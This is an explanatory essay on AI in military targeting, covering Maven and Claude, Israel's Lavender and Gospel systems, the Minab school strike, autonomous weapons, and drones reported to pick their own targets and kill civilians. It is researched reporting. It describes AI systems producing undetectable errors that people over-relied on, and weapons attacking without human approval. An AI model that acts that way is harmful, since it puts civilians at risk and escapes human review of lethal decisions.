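Mistakes by a language model can be harder to notice than a yellow box around a tractor, which anyone who looks at the picture can see. A summary that misstates one of forty intelligence reports reads as smoothly as a correct one, and an analyst can find the mistake only by going back to the reports, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, warned that AI systems can produce false or misleading information in ways that users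 often struggle to detect. The language model in Maven has so far been Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, has since been in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its use.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's speed comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, an August 2024 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system with technology companies during a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The paper compares the corps's targeting cell with the one that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell that many regard as the most efficient in American history. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 people, and the corps matched its performance with about 20.

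This compares a staff in an exercise with a staff in a war, twenty years apart. Networks, drones and weapons also changed in those years, so the software can't be the only cause of the difference. A fairer test would have the same staff run the same exercise with and without Maven. The comparison also measures only the labor needed to produce targets at a certain pace, not how many of the targets were wrong.

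CSET described 1,000 tactical decisions an hour as the "ultimate goal" for Maven and its users, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. By 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, was presenting 1,000 targeting decisions an hour as something Maven could already do, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) by Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths in war. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would make 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds.

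### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed account of what happens to human review at such speeds comes from Gaza, where the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham investigated two systems for +972 Magazine and Local Call. *A Mass Assassination Factory* (Abraham, 2023) reported that the army was using an AI system, the Gospel, to generate more potential targets than ever before. The Gospel marks buildings from which the army believes militants operate. *Lavender*, published in April 2024, described a system that marks people. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

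According to the officers, Lavender looks for people who resemble known militants. The army gave it data on members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the software learned which features they shared. It then searched for these features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists features that such a machine could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, getting a new phone every few months and changing address often. War makes some of these features less informative, because families who flee bombing also change addresses and pass phones around.

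Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. One officer, B., told Abraham that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it didn't have enough targets. The list held 37,000 names at its longest. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to pick out police officers and civil defense workers. The training examples may have contributed to this. A source who had worked with the data team said the examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

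About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent were correct. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, long enough to confirm from a voice that the target was a man, since the militants' armed wings had no women. This check could not catch the most common mistake he described, in which a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man.

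If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained

0.10 × 37,000 = 3,700

people whom the software had marked by mistake. This is not an estimate of deaths, because a name on the list did not always lead to a strike. The error rate is also uncertain. If the sample contained 400 names, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere between about 7 and 13 percent, or between 2,600 and 4,800 people. A lower threshold would probably have made it worse. Abraham's article also describes the check in two ways, as a test of whether people were affiliated with Hamas and as a test of whether they belonged to its military wing. If the staff counted a Hamas office worker as a correct result, more than 10 percent of the people on the list were not fighters.

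A fairly selective program can still produce this many errors. If 33,300 names were right and 3,700 were wrong, the software would have wrongly marked only about one in 600 of the other residents. The same base-rate problem affects missile warning.

The figures also show how much review the army gave up. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could go through the whole list in about 206 hours. At half an hour a name, the review would take 18,500 hours, or 37 days for 50 officers working ten hours a day. A large army could probably manage that if it considered it necessary.

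In these accounts, the way the army attacked its targets endangered civilians more than mistaken identity did. The officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, attacked many of the men at home with their families, and used unguided bombs to save more expensive ones. Among 100 marked men, a 10 percent error rate would mean ten wrong names, while the allowance would permit 1,500 to 2,000 civilian deaths. The allowance was a maximum, and B. said it fell to five per target for a time. People set it, and a more accurate Lavender would not have changed it.

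The Israeli army rejects much of this. It told The Guardian that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, and said that analysts must examine every target independently. Abraham obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture that is hard to reconcile with the denial about prediction. In it, the head of Unit 8200's AI center described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. He also said that people make the final decisions. It is harder to establish how carefully they did so in the first weeks of the war.

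Later work has supported the general account more than its figures. In a NZ Herald report based on interviews with more than a dozen people, some who were familiar with the army's practices said it had greatly raised the number of civilian casualties it would accept, and some thought automation had made this possible. Human Rights Watch documented four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But the 37,000 names, the 10 percent and the 20 seconds still come only from unnamed officers, whose accounts Fortune (2024) said it could not verify.

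### The Iran campaign and the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war against Iran. In the first 24 hours of the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven.

Officials have described AI's role in general terms. Stanley told a Palantir conference that Maven had combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, including which munitions to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In a statement quoted by CSET, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that humans would always decide what to shoot, but that AI could reduce hours or even days of work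 to seconds.

The Decoder cited earlier reports that Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is close to the number of targets struck, but the suggested targets may not be the ones that were struck. None of these accounts gives the number of suggestions that officers rejected.

One of the targets that morning was the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. KEYT reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. ProPublica noted that the United States is the only party to the war known to have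 Tomahawks.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the two by about 2017, and images from the following year show a football field and brightly painted structures. American databases still listed the site as military, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. An analyst recorded some of the changes in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. Such gaps are common in the American military. When CSET studied ammunition supply and air sortie planning, it found that much of the data AI tools would need was kept in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

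Most of what is known about AI's role in the Minab school strike comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg about an unpublished Pentagon investigation. According to Zee News' summary of Bloomberg's report, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, some CENTCOM personnel relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. With Maven, staff did in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and no one from those teams reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

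It is well established that the United States used Maven to prepare and run the campaign. Investigators concluded that overreliance on Maven contributed to this strike, but the public knows of that conclusion only through anonymous officials. There is no published evidence that an AI system chose the school, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish this. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that people were to blame, which is compatible with the later findings because relying too much on software is also a human error.

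The error at Minab began with old data, which human review failed to catch. Nobody has shown that the software malfunctioned, but it lacked a safeguard. Within months of the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies. Palantir's speed in adding them suggests that it could have built them before the war.

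An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school. More than 120 days later, the administration had not directly accepted blame. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the investigation's report until after the November elections at the earliest. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

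### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

It is unclear whether AI played any part in an earlier American strike. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. In al-Qaim, in western Iraq, a strike on a parked car killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few meters away, his family told Airwars. The US military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent the family a letter of condolence.

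The evidence that AI was used comes from Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, who said that month that Project Maven algorithms had helped identify the targets. She also told Bloomberg that the military had been using computer vision to find possible threats. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death two years later, a CENTCOM spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. If the second answer is true, the first is little evidence that AI wasn't used, because investigators would be unlikely to find signs of AI if nobody had recorded its use. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they have not so far examined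 the technology used to choose targets.

An official's public statement therefore supports the claim that AI helped with that night's strikes as a whole. It is only an inference that AI picked out this car, and a further inference that it made a mistake. If the car was a legitimate target and al-Rawi happened to be next to it, he could have died even though the software identified the car correctly. According to the Airwars record of the strike, residents told Reuters that armed groups stored large amounts of weapons in the neighborhood, and US forces attributed some of the damage to a secondary explosion. The record also includes a Facebook post that listed al-Rawi among the dead of a militia brigade, although most sources described him as a civilian.

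Unlike the evidence on Minab, the public evidence here is not enough to blame old data, software or human review. The record-keeping clearly failed, since the command could not tell how it had chosen the target even after accepting that it had killed a civilian there.

### Does faster targeting spare civilians?

The Israeli military claimed that the Gospel helped it find combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). CSIS likewise writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigor or judgment. This is plausible because staff who spend less time collecting data have more time to check it. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. A quick strike can also hit a launcher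 on an empty road before it drives into a town. And B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

Critics answer that commanders use the time saved to attack more targets. Expected civilian deaths depend on two quantities:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike

If the number of strikes rises tenfold, total deaths will fall only if the average number of deaths per strike falls by more than 90 percent. *File* (2023), from the blog Metagora, tabulated figures for Gaza from Abraham's Gospel article. According to these figures, Israel struck about 136 targets a day in its 2021 campaign and 429 a day in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, about 3.2 times as many. To keep daily civilian deaths at the 2021 level, average civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by about 68 percent. But if Abraham's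 sources are right, the army allowed more civilian deaths per strike than before, and officers spent 20 seconds on each name.

In Iran, too, the US military seems to have used the time it saved to lengthen its target list. Planners had less time to finalize targets after the administration ordered an overwhelming assault, and the Pentagon had fewer people working on civilian protection. Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who creates such time pressure cannot use it to excuse skipping precautions.

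The evidence from both wars therefore fits the critics' claim better, though it does not prove that the software caused the additional deaths. Israel widened its definition of a target after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and in both wars political leaders or senior officers wanted a heavy bombardment from the start. Without AI, they might have attacked fewer targets, or the same number with less information. A proper comparison would need the civilian harm per strike with and without AI. Nobody can calculate that while CENTCOM does not know which of its strikes used AI.

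Commanders can decide in advance how to use the time software saves. They could, for example, forbid any strike on a fixed site until somebody has looked at a picture of it from the past month, which at Minab would have shown a football field.

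## Which weapons already attack without an operator's approval?

In Gaza and Iran, officers approved the targets that software proposed, though some took only seconds. Several weapons in service need no such approval. Since 1980, ships have carried guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically, and Israel's Harpy drone searches for radars and attacks them. More recently, Russia and Ukraine have fitted cheap attack drones with software that recognizes vehicles, although a person still picks the target for most of these drones.

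In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) explains that even the most independent autonomous weapons compare their sensor data with a stored profile of a target category that an operator has set. A weapon's freedom depends on how broad that category is and on how large an area and how long it can search. The table is ordered from least freedom to most.

| Weapon | What people choose | What the software does | Does a person approve each attack? |
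|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone with terminal guidance | The individual target | Steers the last stretch | Yes |
| Phalanx, or Aegis in automatic mode | When to switch it on, and what counts as a threat | Picks individual missiles or aircraft and fires | No, but the crew can stop it |
| Bullfrog | Where it stands and when it is on | Detects and tracks drones and aims at them | Not clear |
| Harpy | The search area and the type of radar | Picks a transmitting radar and dives on it | No |
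| Attack drone that searches by camera | The area and the types of object | Picks an object and dives on it | No, if the reports are accurate |

### Missile defense came first

The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that more than twenty other countries have adopted, is a ship's last defense against missiles. According to Sari, it searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input, which is almost the whole kill chain. Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, launches missiles with a much longer range. Its crew can order each launch themselves or use automatic mode, in which the system fires at anything that meets conditions they have entered, such as speed, height and heading, unless somebody stops it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, says the Army's Patriot system can also engage without a person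 pulling the trigger for each shot.

Navies automated defense against anti-ship missiles early because crews have so little time to react. A radar 20 meters above the water can't detect a missile flying at 5 meters until it is about 28 kilometers away, because the earth's curve hides it. At the speed of sound, the missile then reaches the ship in about 80 seconds, and at three times that speed in less than 30. A gun has to hit it within the last two kilometers, which it covers in six seconds at the slower speed and two at the faster.

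The targets also suit simple software. The howitzer classifier had to pick out a few guns among many harmless objects, but hardly anything harmless flies toward a ship at the speed of sound just above the water. A missile is always a military target, and a stray shot on the open sea is unlikely to hit civilians. Aircraft are harder to classify, and Aegis and Patriot crews have both shot down planes that were no threat. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that engineers could trace such accidents afterward because both systems follow fixed if-then rules.

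### Guns against drones

Cheap drones have created a similar problem on land. American forces fighting Iran have fired interceptors that can cost around $4 million at Shahed drones that cost around $35,000, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). In July 2026 the Marine Corps selected a cheaper weapon, the Bullfrog, which mounts an ordinary M240 machine gun on a robotic station that detects, tracks and aims at drones. Its maker, Allen Control Systems, claims a maximum effective range of nearly half a mile and a cost per kill "as low as $10". Under a prototype agreement, the marines will add the gun to a pair of light all-terrain vehicles, one of which is a command post while the other carries electronic equipment for deterring drones (Breaking Defense, 2026).

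It is less clear whether the Bullfrog fires without an operator's approval. The JURIST commentary *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* places it in the American category of autonomous weapons. But the functions it lists, detecting, tracking and aiming, would equally fit a gun that fires only when a marine presses a button.

A Shahed flying at about 50 meters a second crosses half a mile in 16 seconds. That gives a marine time to approve an attack on one drone, but probably not on ten that arrive together. Bullets that miss also fall back down, which is more dangerous beside a town than at sea.

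### Searching for radars

The Harpy searches for targets over enemy territory. Its crew launches it toward an area where they expect air-defense radars, and it circles there until it detects a matching signal, then dives on the source without anyone looking at the site first. Its target category is still narrow, because few civilian devices emit signals like those of military radars, but its seeker registers only radio signals and cannot detect a family living next to the radar. A later Israeli munition, the Harop, also carries a camera, so an operator can choose the target by video.

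### Why attack drones steer themselves at the end

Pilots fly most attack drones over Ukraine by watching video from the drones and sending them commands by radio. Jamming breaks this link, and IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports tens of thousands of jammers along the front.

A drone's radio link to its pilot is weakest just before impact. Radio signals fade with the square of the distance, so as the drone approaches a jammer near the target, the jammer's signal gets stronger and the pilot's gets weaker. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometers from the target and a jammer of equal power is right beside the target. When the drone is 500 meters from the target, it is 19 times as far from the pilot as from the jammer, so the jammer's signal is 19² = 361 times as strong. As the drone descends, trees and buildings also block the pilot's signal, even without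 jamming. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare, said Russia added automatic lock-on to its Molniya drones mainly because of this loss of contact near the ground, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine Vision Tracking*.

Terminal guidance lets a drone continue its attack after losing its link to the pilot. The pilot finds and marks the target. The software stores an image of it and stays locked on even if the target moves, as the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes. A Ukrainian deputy minister told the defense publisher Janes that operators typically select the target from 500 to 1,000 meters away, the range at which Russian tactical jammers tend to work. A drone flying at 25 meters a second covers that distance in 20 to 40 seconds. If the link has failed, the pilot cannot call off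 the attack during that time.

Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, a Romanian summary of New York Times reporting, describes one such attack near the village of Borysivka. A Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses, and jamming had stopped the two ordinary drones a Ukrainian pilot sent to attack it. Another pilot, Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a company led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He selected the building and pressed a button, and the software took over. He lost contact with the drone as it approached, but a second drone filmed it hitting the target. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone inside.

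### How much it helps, and how many drones have it

Pilots say that terminal guidance lets them make strikes that would otherwise be impossible. One pilot, called Mex, told Reuters that without it his unit "simply could not hit" an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometers away (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). Measured hit rates are harder to find, and the most specific figure comes from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm that sells a module costing from $150. The firm says the module raises hit rates two to five times and adds 10 to 20 percent to the price of a drone, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

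The hit rate can rise fivefold only if no more than one in five drones hit their targets without the module, so the upper figure must come from units with poor results, perhaps because of heavy jamming. Even the lower figure would justify the purchase. If the hit rate doubles and the drone costs 20 percent more, each hit costs 40 percent less (1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6).

Ukraine's defense ministry and Brave1, the government's defense technology cluster, held a large trial in September 2026. Drones from seven companies had to fly 2 kilometers, lock on to a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it after the pilot let go of the controls. Each team had up to three attempts, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026). Six of the seven companies passed, according to the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided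 Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. This result doesn't show how often the drones hit their targets. If one hit in three attempts was enough to pass, a drone that hits half the time would pass seven times out of eight.

Ukraine has not published the share of its drones that have terminal guidance either. The Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it gives no starting number. *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) gives the ministry's count of successful drone strikes as 105,800 in January and 200,218 in June. AI-guided strikes cannot exceed total strikes, so if the monthly total has stayed near 200,000, at most about 20,000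 strikes were AI-guided in January, or 19 percent of that month's total. There may have been far fewer. A rise from 300 to 3,000 a month would also be tenfold, but AI-guided strikes would still be less than 2 percent of the total.

Other evidence suggests the share was modest, at least until the spring. In May the New York Times described AI in Ukrainian weapons as at an early stage, according to *Настъпват роботите-убийци*, Dnes.bg's Bulgarian version of the article. The ministry wants all front-line drones to have such technology, and UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets* reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-powered drones.

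### Drones that search for their own targets

Ukraine's Hornet drones appear to use software that finds targets, a short step from software that only keeps a drone locked on to one. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them toward a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them". According to Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, developers trained the system on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Ukraine's defense ministry gives a similar account of its mid-range drones. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026), it says their software holds course by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, distinguishes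 the silhouettes of military equipment and locks on automatically when it identifies the designated type.

The ministry also maintains that a human makes the decision to strike, and both accounts can be true. An operator with a working link might confirm each target that a Hornet finds, which would keep a human in the loop. Or the ministry might count an officer's decision to launch the drone at a stretch of road as the decision to strike, which would make the Hornet an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

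The distinction matters because the Hornets attack supply routes, and a military truck looks much more like a civilian one than a missile looks like an airliner. Training on footage from the same war helps, since a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do poorly over Russia or Germany, as Americans for Responsible Innovation notes. But even good training doesn't enable a model to identify who is driving a type of truck that both armies and farmers use.

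### Claims of killings that nobody approved

In March 2021 the UN Security Council's Panel of Experts on Libya reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked the commander Khalifa Haftar's troops the previous year, as they retreated from forces of the Tripoli government. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to their operator. It named no victim of a Kargu-2 and gave no evidence of how any particular attack had unfolded, though news reports described the episode as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer said that the drone attacks only when an operator pushes a button. The report is good evidence that somebody used the Kargu-2 in Libya, but weak evidence that one chose its own target there.

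A Ukrainian claim made public in June 2026 is more explicit. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who heads the drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist that about two years earlier Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* notes that he was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The drones had no link to their operators and sent back no video. 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports that piloted drones later inspected the area and found, in his words, a couple of soldiers and one truck.

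Nobody has released video or other proof. Inspecting the ground afterward provides only weak evidence, because artillery or another drone could have killed the same soldiers in such a heavily contested place. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones and has said he would like the rules relaxed. Still, he described an experiment that Ukraine's own rules discouraged, and 24 Kanal reports that it was not repeated for that reason.

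The best-documented case is a Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when about six Molniya drones flew toward a gas station 14 kilometers from the front. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that software had chosen the drone's final target, probably propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* quotes Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

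Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that none was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside. One was unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images stored for navigation and the code listing the kinds of objects to attack.

The missing antennas show that no pilot was steering by radio at the end, but not that software chose the target, because a drone can also fly to coordinates entered before launch and use its camera only to navigate. The list of target types is much stronger evidence, but it comes from officials and specialists of a country at war with Russia. The Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Reporters photographed the minicomputers of two other drones, so the conclusion about the fatal one rests partly on its resemblance to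 them. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and other news reports repeat the finding, but they rely on the same investigation, so they add no new evidence.

The accounts differ on how much the software chose. Meduza reports that operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, where the software only had to pick something to hit. Hindustan Times reports that they sent it to an area without designating a target. If Meduza's account is right, people had already decided to attack the gas station, and the software chose something closer to an aiming point. Software probably made the final selection, but people made at least part of the decision that put civilians in danger.

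More such cases may follow. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defense minister until July, said that Ukraine was testing in occupied Crimea systems that select their own targets. Nobody has reported deaths from the Crimean tests.

### What would prove that nobody approved a strike

Proof that a weapon attacked without an operator's approval would have to cover the time before launch as well as the attack. The best evidence would be the weapon's log, if it recorded when the software selected the object, how it classified the object and whether an operator had sent any command first. Investigators would also need the instructions that the crew loaded before the flight, to rule out the possibility that somebody had already marked that particular building or vehicle. A recording of radio traffic during the whole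 flight, or testimony from the crew, could support the log.

Video of an attack rarely shows whether a pilot was steering the drone, a lock-on program was finishing the pilot's attack, or the software had found the target by itself. Hindustan Times points out that the last two kinds of drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer and differ only in their software. Wreckage can show what a drone was able to do, but often not which mode it was in, and the explosion may destroy the memory that would show this. Radio silence does not prove that a drone was attacking by itself, because both armies use drones that trail a fiber-optic cable and transmit nothing by radio while a pilot controls them to the end.

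The side that launched the weapon holds most of the good evidence, and it may want to hide an unlawful attack or exaggerate a new capability. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia could read the minicomputer only because nobody had encrypted it. Beskrestnov examined another Russian drone that neither sent nor received signals and concluded that it could find and attack targets on its own, according to BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. But showing that a similar drone had used those abilities in a given attack would require a log.

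### Swarms

In a swarm, drones share information and divide the work among themselves, for example by assigning each drone a vehicle to attack. A large group of drones is not necessarily a swarm. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with 117 drones smuggled into Russia. Ukraine's security service said that AI took over the flight when drones lost contact with their pilots. This is terminal guidance on each drone, which does not require the drones to coordinate. The drones at Zaporizhzhia flew as a group but transmitted no radio signals that they could have used to divide up targets.

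According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, Ukrainian forces regularly attack with small swarms of drones that coordinate automatically under a single human pilot. Russia uses mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. This helps against jamming, but relaying a signal is much simpler than assigning targets.

Claims about large swarms rest mainly on announcements. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed more than 200 fixed-wing drones controlled by one soldier, and a military researcher said they could plan their own flight paths when jammed. Nobody has independently verified this. The footage cannot show whether the drones divide targets among themselves, or whether they could keep doing so while an enemy jams the links between them.

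## What changes in the decision to fire when a machine makes it?

Soldiers are unloading shells from an army truck beside a road outside a village. A gunner two kilometers away watches them through the sight of a missile launcher. He can see their uniforms, the crates and how close the truck is to the nearest house. If a school bus pulls up behind the truck, or the soldiers surrender, he can hold his fire. Once he shoots, the missile takes perhaps ten seconds to arrive, so what he knew when he fired is ten seconds old when it hits.

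Suppose an officer uses autonomous weapons instead. At two o'clock she launches 30 drones programmed to attack military vehicles along 12 kilometers of that road for the next hour. At 2:40 the software in one drone matches the same truck to a stored profile, and the drone dives into it and destroys it. The gunner judged this particular truck just before he fired, but the officer judged only a type of target, an area and a period, 40 minutes before the strike.

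She therefore doesn't know which vehicle a drone will hit, exactly where, or when. It could hit this truck or one of the same model that a farmer bought from the army, in an open field or outside a clinic. By 2:40 the soldiers might have left, and villagers might be using the truck to flee. An artillery crew often can't see its target either, but somebody has identified a particular truck at the coordinates the crew fires at.

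### Who verifies the target, and when

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war and promotes the law of war, concludes from this that the attack begins when the officer activates the weapons (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). It says that before activating them, she must make sure that every strike they might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period. She must also allow for changes she can reasonably foresee, such as a school bus due at half past two.

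Sari thinks nobody can fully verify a drone's targets in advance. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and he argues that this duty concerns the particular object they attack. An officer may know that rocket launchers are military objects, but this doesn't tell her whether the object a sensor has just found is a launcher or a truck. Sari divides verification into four tasks: collecting information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the target. The officer can decide in advance that a category of object is military, but the drone has to do the confirming and some of the collecting and assessing.

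The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Sari replies that if this were right, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but neither the ICRC nor most states do. Sari finds nothing in the treaty that reserves this judgment for people, and thinks the question is whether a machine can make it well enough. The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but Sari doubts that anyone can separate these neatly from legal ones.

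### Distinction: what a weapon can recognize

Engineers can give a weapon a profile of its target, such as a silhouette, a heat pattern or a radar signal, and a map of places where it must not attack. The profile works best if it captures what makes the object a lawful target. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy homes in on radar emissions, which also define its category of target. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, is trained to recognize a type of target by its appearance. An operator normally assigns each bomb its target. If a crew instead sent such a weapon to search by itself, it would have to rely on appearance, which is only an indirect sign of military status.

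Lawyers call tanks, warships and military radars military objectives "by nature". Other objects qualify only through their use, location or purpose. The ICRC's example is a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. An enemy may attack it only while the army is using it, but its shape is the same after the owner gets it back. A weapon set to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could just as easily attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. An overhead camera may not show whether a civilian driving an army truck is delivering shells, which would make the truck a lawful target, or hay from his own farm, which would not.

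People are harder still to judge because their status can change within seconds. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. A man laying down his rifle can look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. A wounded man may lie still or wave his arms in pain. The ICRC thinks that using weapons that can't recognize such people, and especially using them in large numbers, could amount to an illegal refusal to take prisoners. It therefore wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

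Sari doesn't think that difficult judgments rule out machines in principle. The law presumes that a person or object is civilian when there is doubt, and a weapon can apply this presumption by holding its fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. Another lawyer he cites regards the objection as a technological one that better software may overcome. The confidence threshold is a fair answer for objects, but for surrender it assumes that the weapon's confidence will fall at the right moment. A program that has learned to recognize only "soldier" may score a man with his hands up as highly as one who is still fighting.

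A ban on targeting people would not completely solve the problem of surrender. If a tank crew stops, climbs out and surrenders beside the tank, the tank still matches a drone's target profile. A human gunner would see the crew, but a drone that looks only for tanks would still dive at it.

### The same weapon on two different days

How often a weapon attacks the wrong vehicles depends on the traffic as well as on the software. Suppose that the classifier in the officer's drones detects 95 percent of military vehicles and mistakes 2 percent of civilian ones for military. These figures are invented. During the hour the drones examine 20 military and 200 civilian vehicles, and they attack everything that the classifier labels as military:

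- military vehicles attacked: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- civilian vehicles attacked: 0.02 × 200 = 4

Four of the 23 attacks, or about 17 percent, hit civilians. The next day only 2 military vehicles are left, and the officer launches the same drones again. On average, they will now attack 1.9 military vehicles and still 4 civilian ones, so about 68 percent of the attacks will hit civilians. The share rises because the first day's attacks left fewer military vehicles to hit. The same base-rate problem affects missile warning.

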